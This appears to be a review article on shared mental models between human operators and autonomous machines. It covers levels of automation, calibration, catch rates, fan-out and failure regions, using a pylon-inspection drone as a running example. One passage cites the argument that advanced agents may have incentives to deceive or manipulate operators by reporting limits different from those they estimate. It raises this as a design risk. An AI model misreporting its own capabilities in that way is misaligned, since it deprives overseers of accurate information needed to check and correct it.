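# Common mental models between human operators and autonomous machines: reducing needless oversight and error when both can take the initiative

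## Shared initiative, mental models and oversight: the terms and an example

A common mental model is a pair of models, one in the operator's head and one in the autonomous machine's software, that agree with each other and are accurate about what each party can and cannot do. The operator is the person who works with the machine and is responsible for its decisions, such as a driver, a pilot, a clinician or the user of a software agent. An operator who knows where the machine fails can check it there and leave it alone elsewhere, and a machine with an accurate model of the operator can ask for help when the operator is able to give it.

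Much of the research concerns cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and power grids, in which software senses and acts on physical processes. *Living in a networked world* (Geisberger and Broy, 2015), a research agenda for the German engineering academy acatech, describes them as open, networked systems that interpret data from sensors and act directly on the physical world through actuators. A human cyber-physical system also includes the operators, so that engineers design and analyse the people and the machine as one system.

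Suppose a drone inspects the pylons of a power line while one operator supervises it from the ground. The drone photographs each pylon, and its software classifies the steelwork as sound or damaged and gives a confidence level for each finding. The operator can open any photograph, overrule a finding, order another pass or take the controls. The drone can also pause and send the operator a question. The drone works well in most weather, but when glare from low sun reflects off the metal, its software misses cracks and reports damage that is not there. Glare is the drone's failure region, meaning the set of conditions in which a machine errs much more often than elsewhere.

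If the operator studied every photograph, the drone would save little work. The oversight burden is the time and attention that an operator spends on monitoring, checking, approving and correcting a machine. An operator who doesn't know about the trouble with glare will probably accept findings from sunny evenings that are likely wrong (over-reliance) and recheck findings from overcast mornings that are likely right (under-reliance). The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the operator detects when checking. It may fall in glare too, because the operator is looking at the same washed-out photograph. Asking the operator to check that photograph would then gain nothing, but a second pass from the shaded side might help.

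### Levels of automation, and why one level is not enough

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the spread of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In supervisory control a computer runs the process, and the operator watches and steps in now and then. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out the best-known scale of how much the computer does. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

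1. The person does the whole job and gives the computer only the execution.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
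7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program selects the matter for a report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The important changes are in the middle levels. At level 5 the machine needs the person's consent to act, at level 6 the person can veto the action, and from level 7 upward the person learns of the action only afterward, if at all.

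Shared initiative, also called "mixed initiative", is an arrangement in which either the person or the machine may start, take over or hand back a decision. Such a system has no single level on the scale. Within one flight, the drone works at level 7 in cloud, where it classifies pylons and reports afterwards, at level 5 when it pauses to get approval for a second pass, and near level 1 when the operator takes the controls. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handover. A label like "level 6" describes the system only between handovers. Most of the difficulty lies in what triggers a handover, who may trigger it and whether the other party notices, and the label leaves these out.

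Even at a single moment, one number may not be enough to describe a system's level of autonomy. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) imagines guards who watch a building complex with cameras and image-recognition software. The guards come to trust the software to detect any intrusion, so they stop studying the screens. They also find that it mistakes dogs for people and several trespassers for one. They therefore let it raise alarms by itself but limit its authority to nondestructive action. They might extend that authority if the software could give accurate confidence levels for its identifications. Detection and response thus have different levels of autonomy. The guards' understanding of what the software does well determines these levels, which change as that understanding improves.

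A system that moves between levels also creates a risk of mode confusion, in which the operator has a false belief about which mode the machine is in, and so about what it will do next. Geisberger and Broy take an example from the sociologist Johannes Weyer. In a car with a rain sensor, a motionless windscreen wiper may be off, or it may be on and waiting for more rain. In the cars Weyer describes, switching off the ignition also switches off the wiper, so the lever can stand at "on" while the wiper is off. A driver who relies on the lever's position, as drivers of older cars rightly did, will then be mistaken. Mode confusion can have serious consequences. The National Research Council committee counts incomplete awareness of the states of the aircraft and its automated equipment among the factors in the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013.

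### What a mental model is

In psychology, a mental model is the set of beliefs someone uses to explain and predict how a system behaves. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, describes mental models as long-term knowledge structures and traces the theory to Philip Johnson-Laird's work in the early 1980s, with forerunners as early as 1943. A related term, situation awareness, refers to someone's grasp of the current facts. The operator's belief that glare spoils the drone's findings is part of their mental model, while their awareness that the sun is now behind the next pylon is part of their situation awareness. The operator needs the belief about glare to see why the sun's position matters.

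People's mental models are simplified, and often serve them well even when false. The review repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who pressed a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. The habit was superstitious, but it reliably cleared the calculator. The review also cites older studies of system control in which the models that researchers attributed to expert operators differed systematically from the true system. It would therefore be a mistake to require an operator's model to be a smaller version of the engineer's. The drone's operator doesn't need a theory of image classification, but does need to know when the findings go wrong.

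For the machine, a "model" is simply whatever its software stores or computes about the task, its own performance and the person. The drone's model of itself might be a table of error rates by lighting condition, or just the confidence attached to each finding. That confidence is useful to the operator if it is calibrated, meaning that among all findings with confidence $c$, a share $c$ turns out to be right.

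A software update can change a machine's model overnight, whereas human mental models generally change slowly. According to the review, researchers disagree about how human models change. Some think they develop gradually, while others think they change in spurts, when a new model replaces the old one. In either case, an operator may go on supervising a drone as if it still worked the way it did before an update.

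### Agreement, accuracy and coverage

Sharing a model is not enough, though people often speak as if it were. Three properties are involved, and a system can have one without the others. Here $p(x)$ is the true probability that the drone's finding is right in condition $x$, $h(x)$ is the operator's estimate of that probability, and $m(x)$ is the drone software's estimate.

- Agreement means that $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ are close to each other.
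- Accuracy means that each of them is close to $p(x)$.
- Coverage means that the accuracy extends to the conditions that matter, those in which a wrong estimate would lead to a costly decision.

Accuracy brings agreement with it, because the distance between the two estimates cannot exceed the sum of their errors:

$$|h(x)-m(x)| \le |h(x)-p(x)| + |m(x)-p(x)|.$$

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If the operator and the software both wrongly rate the drone as excellent in glare, they agree perfectly, but the drone misses cracks and nobody looks for them. Agreement is a tempting measure of success because it only requires comparing two estimates, whereas measuring accuracy requires checking the pylons for cracks.

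Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that most research treats the person who receives a machine's advice as fixed, although that person's beliefs change with continued use. They worry that the user's model drifts into line with the machine's, so that the user accepts bad advice more readily and the pair loses the benefit of having two different judges. They want designers to protect the user's awareness of where the strengths of person and machine complement each other, alongside knowledge of the domain and of how the machine processes information. The paper is conceptual and its propositions have yet to be tested, but it follows logically that a user who has come to judge exactly as the machine does will not catch its errors.

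Coverage is the easiest of the properties to overlook, because averages hide its absence. Let $w(x)$ be the share of the drone's photographs that it takes in condition $x$. The operator's average error about the drone is then

$$\sum_x w(x)\,|h(x)-p(x)|.$$

If glare is rare, it has little weight in this sum, so the sum can be close to zero even when the operator is badly mistaken about glare. Similarly, a drone may be well calibrated over a whole year, with confidence that matches its success rate, and still be overconfident on every sunny evening. A useful common mental model must therefore be accurate in each condition, starting with those where the machine fails.

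### Six models and the truth

So far we have considered only beliefs about the drone's ability. The operator's ability matters too, and each party has beliefs about both itself and the other. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) sorts these beliefs into six models, alongside the true task, which neither party knows. In the paper's notation, the superscript shows what the model describes ($H$ for the human, $R$ for the robot or other AI agent, $\ast$ for the whole task), and the subscript shows who holds it. The paper omits the subscript when a party's model describes itself.

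| Model | Notation | What it might contain in the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | $M^{\ast}$ | The drone misses cracks in glare; the operator finds them only in a clear photograph |
| Operator's model of the task | $M^{\ast}_{h}$ | "Wind blurs the pictures, so windy days need checking" |
| Operator's model of self | $M^{H}$ | "I can see any crack that the drone can miss" |
| Operator's model of the drone | $M^{R}_{h}$ | "The drone flags whatever it cannot read" |
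| Drone's model of the task | $M^{\ast}_{r}$ | Which pylons to inspect, and how often the operator really corrects an error |
| Drone's model of itself | $M^{R}$ | The same high confidence in every light |
| Drone's model of the operator | $M^{H}_{r}$ | An estimate of which photographs the operator expects to be able to judge |

The operator's model of the drone, $M^{R}_{h}$, is a belief about how the drone rates itself, while the operator's view of what the drone can really do is part of the model of the task, $M^{\ast}_{h}$. An operator can therefore believe, without contradiction, that the drone is poor in glare and that its software rates it as good in glare. This is the best state of mind for the drone's operator, because the first belief is a reason to check the drone and the second is a reason not to wait for it to request a check.

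The operator in the table, by contrast, misses the crack in the pylon. The drone's software assigns high confidence in every light, so it sends the operator no question on a sunny evening. The operator expects a flag whenever a photograph is unreadable and takes the lack of one to mean that the pylon is undamaged. Both act consistently with their own models. The operator also checks the photographs from windy days, where nothing is wrong. The same false beliefs cause both the error and the needless checking.

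Zahedi and colleagues find that systems use these models in two ways. In model communication, one party tries to change the other's model by explaining or by acting in a revealing manner. For example, a drone could report that it cannot judge steelwork against the sun. In model following, a party leaves the other's beliefs as they are and chooses its behaviour with them in mind, as when the drone keeps to the route that the operator expects. In every work they discuss where the machine tries to correct the person's own model, the designers implicitly assumed that the machine's picture of that model was right ($M^{H}_{r}=M^{H}$), even though this is one of the things a common mental model has to achieve.

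The models can be nested further, as when the drone's software estimates what the operator thinks about it, and so on. Zahedi and colleagues stop at one level, arguing that people seldom reason through many levels and that most existing systems avoid deeper nesting.

### From human teams to cyber-physical systems

Sharolyn Converse, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas proposed shared mental models in the early 1990s to study training in human teams. According to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, their central claim is that members who understand their task and each other's roles in a similar way can predict what their teammates need and will do, and so perform better. The review finds that research on human teams supports this link, though researchers still dispute how much of the improvement shared knowledge explains. The review is more cautious about teams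 of people and machines, because both the person and the machine must form models of the team, and inconsistent terms and a lack of good measures hold back the research.

Computer scientists approached the problem by asking who should act next. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described a program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted help scheduling a meeting. Depending on that probability and the consequences of a wrong guess, the program scheduled the meeting, asked first or did nothing. James Allen's *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999) treated initiative as passing back and forth in a dialogue, so that each party contributes what it does best. Both approaches give the machine a model of the person, with less attention to the person's model of the machine. This does little harm when the worst outcome is an unwanted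 calendar entry.

Common mental models matter more when the machine moves through traffic. Geisberger and Broy devote a section of their research agenda to human-machine interaction and shared control. They call for users and system components to have aligned models of the situation, the options and the actions. Their research topics include self-assessment in different contexts of use and the mutual awareness of people and systems, including each other's condition, capabilities and operating modes. The agenda covers nearly all of the six models. Mutual awareness concerns the models of the other, self-assessment the models of oneself, and a consistent reading of the situation the models of the task. Geisberger and Broy also explain why the problem is harder on the road than in the cockpit. Pilots have had specialist instruction and practice in responding to critical situations, while most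 drivers have had neither and may lose the skills they need in an emergency by relying on the assistance. The section lists questions but gives no procedure for building the models and no test of whether anyone has succeeded. Later work went further, with a reference architecture for human cyber-physical systems that includes each party's model of the other in the design.

AI safety research took up the same questions through the problem of controlling very capable systems. The part on control in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, contains several elements of a common mental model. Mallah writes that a system should have a clear expectation of whether the human is experienced, skilled and ready enough for what it will ask, which is the machine's model of the operator. In a short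 entry on control transfer, he calls for identifying when control should pass to or from humans. Under monitoring, he lists methods that help people understand what an agent is doing and why, which would improve the operator's model of the machine. He does not connect these elements, and the part on control neither requires the two models to agree nor treats a common mental model as a design goal.

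In the same pages, Mallah argues that most goals would by default give advanced agents incentives to deceive or manipulate the operator, a difficulty that the research on teams mostly leaves aside. A machine could then have an accurate model of its own limits and report a different one. This is not a concern with the pylon drones, but it shows that the scheme also requires the machine's reports about itself to match what its software has estimated.

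## Estimating what checking costs and what wrong beliefs add

Suppose the drone makes 200 decisions in a shift, 160 in clear light and 40 in glare. Its software is wrong 1% of the time in clear light and 20% of the time in glare. On average, that makes 1.6 errors in clear light and 8 in glare, or 9.6 a shift. Checking a decision takes the operator 30 seconds and catches 90% of errors. For simplicity, every error counts equally, and the operator never overturns a correct decision.

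| What the operator checks | Minutes spent | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 decisions | 100 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| The 40 decisions in glare | 20 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 40 decisions in wind | 20 | 1.7 | 7.9 |

The last row describes an operator who wrongly blames the wind for the drone's mistakes. Wind is unrelated to glare here, so decisions made in wind contain errors at the average rate of 4.8%, and checking 40 of them catches no more errors than checking 40 photographs at random. For the same 20 minutes of checking, the false belief leads to about 5.5 more errors than an accurate belief about glare. An operator who doesn't know where the drone fails would have to check about 167 photographs at random, which takes 83 minutes, to get down to 2.4 errors. An accurate belief about glare therefore saves 63 minutes a shift for the same number of errors.

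Selective checking is not free, however. It leaves 2.4 errors where full checking leaves about 1, because it lets through everything the drone gets wrong in clear light. Catching most of those errors takes another 80 minutes, or about 56 minutes for each error caught, compared with less than 3 minutes in glare. Whether that is worth paying depends on the error. A missed crack that could bring down a pylon surely justifies an hour of someone's time, while a false report of damage that leads to one unnecessary flight may not. (The same comparison, between the cost of an error and the cost of the operator's time, underlies the rule for when a machine should ask for help.)

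So far the catch rate has been 90% whatever the operator does. If checking everything makes the operator worse at checking, the comparison changes. With a catch rate of $c$, full checking leaves $9.6(1-c)$ errors. It does as well as checking only glare when

$$9.6(1-c) = 2.4, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 0.75.$$

If checking everything lowers the catch rate below 75%, checking only the cases with glare leaves fewer errors and takes a fifth of the time. This break-even point is the catch rate under selective checking multiplied by the share of all errors that fall in the failure region, here $0.9 \times 8/9.6 = 0.75$. It is lower if the errors are more scattered or are hard to see even for an attentive operator. If washed-out photographs cut the catch rate in glare to 60%, it falls to 50%.

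A machine's overall accuracy therefore does not determine how much oversight it needs. A drone that made the same 9.6 errors, but spread evenly across all conditions, would have no failure region, and getting down to 2.4 errors would take the full 83 minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in software agents built on language models, cites a comparable case from an evaluation called READY. Two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone, but one needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach a reliability target of 76%, while the other needed 29.6%. Possible causes of such a gap include how the errors are spread and how well each system's confidence tracks its mistakes.

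### Why catch rates fall

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument that people are poor monitors. The paper deals mainly with process plants, where computers run normal operation and operators watch for faults. Citing vigilance studies that go back to 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than they can and takes more into account.

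By that standard, 100 minutes is too long to spend checking photographs. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly, though, because judging a new photograph every 30 seconds keeps a person busier than watching a steady dial.

Bainbridge also describes what researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who only monitors a process gradually loses the ability to take it over. Manual skills fade without use, particularly the sense of timing, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act with almost no preparation. Alarms usually mean that something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator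 needs more skill than average despite having less. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and contains no new experiment. Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America later tested the part about monitoring. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes an experiment in which 24 adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. The software corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to spot each one it missed. The instructions told them to focus on the joystick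 and fuel tasks, but also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch its failures.

For half of the participants, the software's reliability was constant: it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks in four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the software off without warning in the last two blocks.

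The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, participants whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures. The detection rate of those whose software had constant reliability stayed low, and although it improved when the software stopped working completely, they never caught up. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they monitored by hand. They also performed equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group had not moved its attention from those tasks to the gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues call the effect complacency and suggest that people who use automation of constant reliability form a fixed view early on of how good it is.

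In a journal article apparently on the same research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that detection became substantially worse under constant reliability after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. An operator who only checks photographs may therefore keep a catch rate near 90%, at least for a while, and full checking would then leave the fewest errors. An operator who is also flying a second drone is much more likely to fall below 75%.

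It is less clear whether the rarity of errors causes people to miss them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the human factors literature as showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. If so, selective checking has a further advantage, because one in five of the glare photographs contains an error, against about one in 21 of all photographs. But in the 1992 experiment, participants who had to catch seven failures per block did no better than those who had to catch two. That experiment compared only two failure rates, both far higher than most buyers would accept in a real product, so it provides little evidence about a drone that is wrong once in a hundred decisions. The researchers suspected that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, which they did not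 test.

Researchers have since observed this decline in vigilance in other people who monitor automation, including those who detect network intrusions, operate semi-automated trains and control industrial processes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) extends the question to people who supervise AI coding agents. Participants checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, or the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. They checked more after visible failures. One participant thought all three tasks had gone well but had failed one, and checked more thoroughly in the next round. Another became suspicious of later outputs after noticing one obvious error. These are the participants' own accounts, although the study also found behavioural evidence that signs of failure interrupt routine acceptance. These accounts fit the finding that variable reliability keeps people alert. However,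 someone who becomes suspicious of everything after one error has more to check and still doesn't know where the machine fails.

An organisation has to test its operators to learn their catch rate, because errors that everyone missed go unrecorded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A handful of planted errors gives too imprecise an estimate. If an operator catches 18 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% and includes the break-even point. With 45 out of 50, the interval narrows to about 79% to 96%. Bainbridge's objection to this kind of remedy is that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures will make operators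 distrust the system. Telling the operator after each check which errors were planted should reduce that risk, because the operator then need not hold them against the drone.

### Neglect time and fan-out

The oversight burden also limits how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to calculate that limit. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work without attention before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, $IE$, is roughly the time the operator needs to deal with the robot on each visit. The robot then takes up a fraction $IE/(IE+NT)$ of the operator's time, and the number of robots the operator can handle, called the fan-out, is the inverse of that fraction:

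$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IE+NT}{IE} = \frac{NT}{IE}+1.$$

If each visit takes 1 minute and a drone can then fly for 9 minutes by itself, the operator can visit nine other drones before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 10. An operator who distrusts the drones and returns to each after 4 minutes can run only 5, even though the drones are just as capable, and half of the visits are unnecessary. Olsen and Goodrich note that neglect time measured from actual use depends on trust, because users who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner.

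Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found the same effect when they tried to validate the formula with simulated robots. They first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals in a maze and timing them until they got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that users often gave the robots shorter goals because they did not trust them to work around small obstacles. Users also saw dead ends coming and redirected robots before they got stuck. Those redirections came from an accurate belief about the robots' limits, so a short neglect time does not by itself indicate distrust.

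Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the average time a robot makes progress after a command, and divided it by interaction time to get the fan-out. Their formula has no "plus one", but the two versions give the same result if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, because activity time then includes the interaction. If the drones instead hover during each visit, an operator with a neglect time of 9 minutes still has ten drones in rotation, but only nine are working at any moment.

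In the main experiment, groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze with 18 robots. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a better type bounced off them, and the best planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners. With fewer obstacles, the average for planners rose to 9.1. The interaction effort computed from these figures was about the same for all three types, as the formula predicts for robots with the same controls. When people had a smaller screen that required scrolling, the computed effort rose by 25% to 46%.

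The formula has limits, some of which these experiments exposed. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out which one needs attention and remember what it was doing, so a real fleet will usually have a lower fan-out than a calculation based on one robot suggests. The simulated robots also never crashed, so users probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. Most importantly here, fan-out only measures how many robots an operator can attend to. An over-reliant operator who leaves each drone alone for 19 minutes has an apparent fan-out of 20, but the formula by itself does not count the cracks that the fleet misses.

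An accurate model of the drone lets the operator vary the interval between checks. Suppose that the right interval is 4 minutes in glare and 9 minutes in clear light, and that each drone spends a fifth of its time in glare. Each drone then takes up 12% of the operator's attention on average, so the operator can run about eight drones, compared with five for an operator who checks each drone every 4 minutes in all conditions. The operator can run eight only if the drones meet glare at different times. If the evening sun affects the whole fleet at once, the limit is five while the glare lasts.

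### Which failure regions people can learn

All of this assumes an operator can find out where the machine fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied which kinds of failure region people learn from experience. They used a game in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser named Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. A worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 cents if wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but paid nothing. The researchers made the defects random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

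Workers improved with practice, often in small steps. In one recorded game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too, but later made a mistake on another red one. After about 45 rounds, the worker had connected Marvin's mistakes on red and blue circles and made few errors afterwards.

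Workers earned more when the failure region was simple, such as red squares, than when it combined two descriptions, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations to consider. When Marvin made errors only inside the failure region, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% over the game, even if Marvin was sometimes right inside the region. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

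That last result may overstate how hard the boundary is to learn. With these payoffs, accepting Marvin's advice pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Outside the failure region Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred there. Workers who pressed "compute" every time gave up very little, so they had little reason to learn the boundary. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not really trying, which may have also excluded some who tried but failed to learn.

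The drone's failure region is simple because it depends only on glare, but it is also inconsistent. The drone is right four times out of five in glare and occasionally wrong in clear light. Judging by these experiments, an operator will probably find the failure region hard to learn without help.

Later research suggests that a better mental model doesn't always improve oversight. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Participants given a structural description, which explained how the assistant works, understood it better and found it more usable than those given a different description, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Bansal and colleagues had studied beliefs about when a system errs, whereas understanding how it works may increase someone's confidence in it without revealing where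 it fails. Direct comparisons of error patterns are still scarce (*Navigating AI Errors*, 2026).

Real operators also get less feedback than the players of the game, who learned the result of every choice. The operator who blames the wind checks 40 windy photographs a shift and finds 1.7 errors on average. These errors all occurred in wind, so they seem to confirm the belief, and the operator never sees the errors in the unchecked photographs. Checking 20 randomly chosen photographs a shift would take 10 minutes and reveal the pattern fairly soon. After five shifts, the operator would have found, on average, between three and four errors among 20 photographs taken in glare and about one among 80 taken in clear light.

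## Establishing what the machine can and cannot do

An operator who discovers the trouble with glare through random checks does so on live inspections, while cracks in the unchecked photographs go unnoticed. The drone's maker or buyer can find the failure region earlier by testing, and can then give the operator a statement of what the drone can do. "95.2% accurate" is true of the drone's 200 decisions in a shift, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to check. A useful statement gives the task, the conditions, the success rate under those conditions and the consequence of a failure. For the drone, it might read:

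The software uses photographs taken from 5 to 15 metres away to classify the steelwork of pylons as sound or damaged. It is right 99% of the time in clear light and 80% in glare. In glare, it reports damage that is not there and misses cracks, which then stay in the pylon until the next inspection.

Engineers of automated cars call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for a delivery truck, whose software can avoid pursuers over a range of 80 km with a 200 kg load, at up to 50 km/h, while its sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. The maker claims nothing about how the system performs outside its domain. A failure region can lie inside the domain, as glare does if the maker lets the drone keep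 classifying pylons in it. If the maker excludes glare instead, the drone needs a way to detect it, and someone else has to inspect the pylons in glare.

The success rate matters as much as the conditions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures software agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of 320 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. But few operators would hand over tasks that the agent fails half the time. If, for illustration, the odds of success halved whenever the task got twice as long, an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 80 minutes, 95% on those of up to 17 minutes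 and 99% on those of about 3 minutes. Someone could truthfully describe this agent as able to do five-hour tasks or three-minute tasks, depending on the success rate required.

People without technical training seem to understand success rates, and they want descriptions of failures too. For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and asked the rest whether they would want a robot to do various household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. They saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, taken from real robot evaluations. Each kind of information made participants more likely to say they had enough information to judge the robot, and success rates had a larger effect than failure descriptions.

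However, people can feel well informed without being so. One of the study's sample statements gives a success rate of four out of five, or 80%. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%, so a statement of competence should also give the number of trials. The study also presented some test results to participants as the robot's own estimates, so it can't show how people respond when a robot's estimate of itself is wrong.

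### Calibration, on average and by region

A machine can also attach a confidence to each decision. A standard measure of how well calibrated that confidence is, or how closely it matches actual success, is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the findings into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps:

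$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of findings in group $b$, $N$ is the total number, $a_b$ is the share of the group that is right and $c_b$ is its average confidence.

Suppose the drone's software reports 95.2% confidence for every photograph. All 200 findings fall into one group, and because 95.2% of them are right, the calibration error is zero. But the reported confidence is 3.8 percentage points too low in clear light and 15.2 points too high in glare. The two gaps cancel because clear light is four times as common as glare. With the same number on every photograph, the operator can only choose at random which photographs to check.

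Calibration by region requires confidence to match the success rate within each region, so overconfidence in one region can't cancel out underconfidence in another. Software that reports 99% confidence in clear light and 80% in glare meets this requirement if it succeeds at those rates. An evaluator should look at the largest gap between confidence and success in any region, as well as the average.

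Another common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct finding and 0 for an error:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

The constant report has a Brier score of 0.0457 and the regional report has 0.0399, where lower is better. The useful report therefore scores better, but by a margin a buyer might dismiss. Most of either score comes from errors that nobody can predict from the light alone.

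The operator's choice of what to check depends on discrimination, which is how well the machine's reported confidence separates correct findings from wrong ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for the constant report, which is no better than chance, and about 83% for the regional one. A machine can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If the software reported 99.9% confidence in clear light and 99% in glare, the operator would know which photographs to check first but would probably conclude that none needed checking.

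### Finding failure regions in test data

Someone has to identify the regions before they can measure calibration in each. The simplest method is to collect photographs of pylons whose true condition is known, record conditions such as light, wind and distance for each photograph, and compare error rates across those conditions. With 40 test photographs in glare and 8 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 10% to 35%. That is enough to show that glare is much worse than clear light, but not to give a precise error rate for glare.

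Errors may also depend on a combination of conditions, such as wet steel under a low sun. A decision tree algorithm can find such combinations by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever condition best separates right findings from wrong ones. If nobody recorded the conditions, software can group photographs that look alike and pick out the groups with many errors, though a person still has to work out what the photographs in a group have in common.

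An evaluator who tries more conditions will find more false failure regions. Among 20 irrelevant conditions, a test at the usual 5% significance level will on average flag one by chance, so the evaluator should confirm any region on new photographs. The description of a region also has to suit the operator. Since workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiments did better with simple failure regions, "when the camera faces a low sun" may be more useful than an exact rule with four conditions, even if it covers some photographs that the drone classifies well.

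No analysis of test data can find failures that occur only in conditions the tests did not cover. If all the test flights took place in summer, the results contain nothing about snow. The software can at least detect that a new photograph is unlike its training data, for instance by measuring the distance between the photograph's features and those of the nearest training examples. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use this kind of distance in a two-stage check. The first stage predicts from similar past cases whether a robot will succeed. The second estimates whether that prediction is correct, using the distance to the training data along with signals such as how much of the task is complete and how the robot's performance so far compares with the required standard.

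An input's familiarity is not a reliable guide to its difficulty. Dark steel may stand out well against the first snow the drone encounters, and glare may hide cracks even if it is common in the training photographs. A warning that an input is unfamiliar is a reason to check it until there are test results, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that the finding is right.

### How a robot can assess itself before a task

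Operators often have to decide whether to send a machine on a new task, which test results don't cover. The machine can simulate the task first. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) describes a framework that uses simulation to estimate a robot's chance of success, where it is most likely to fail and how long the task will take.

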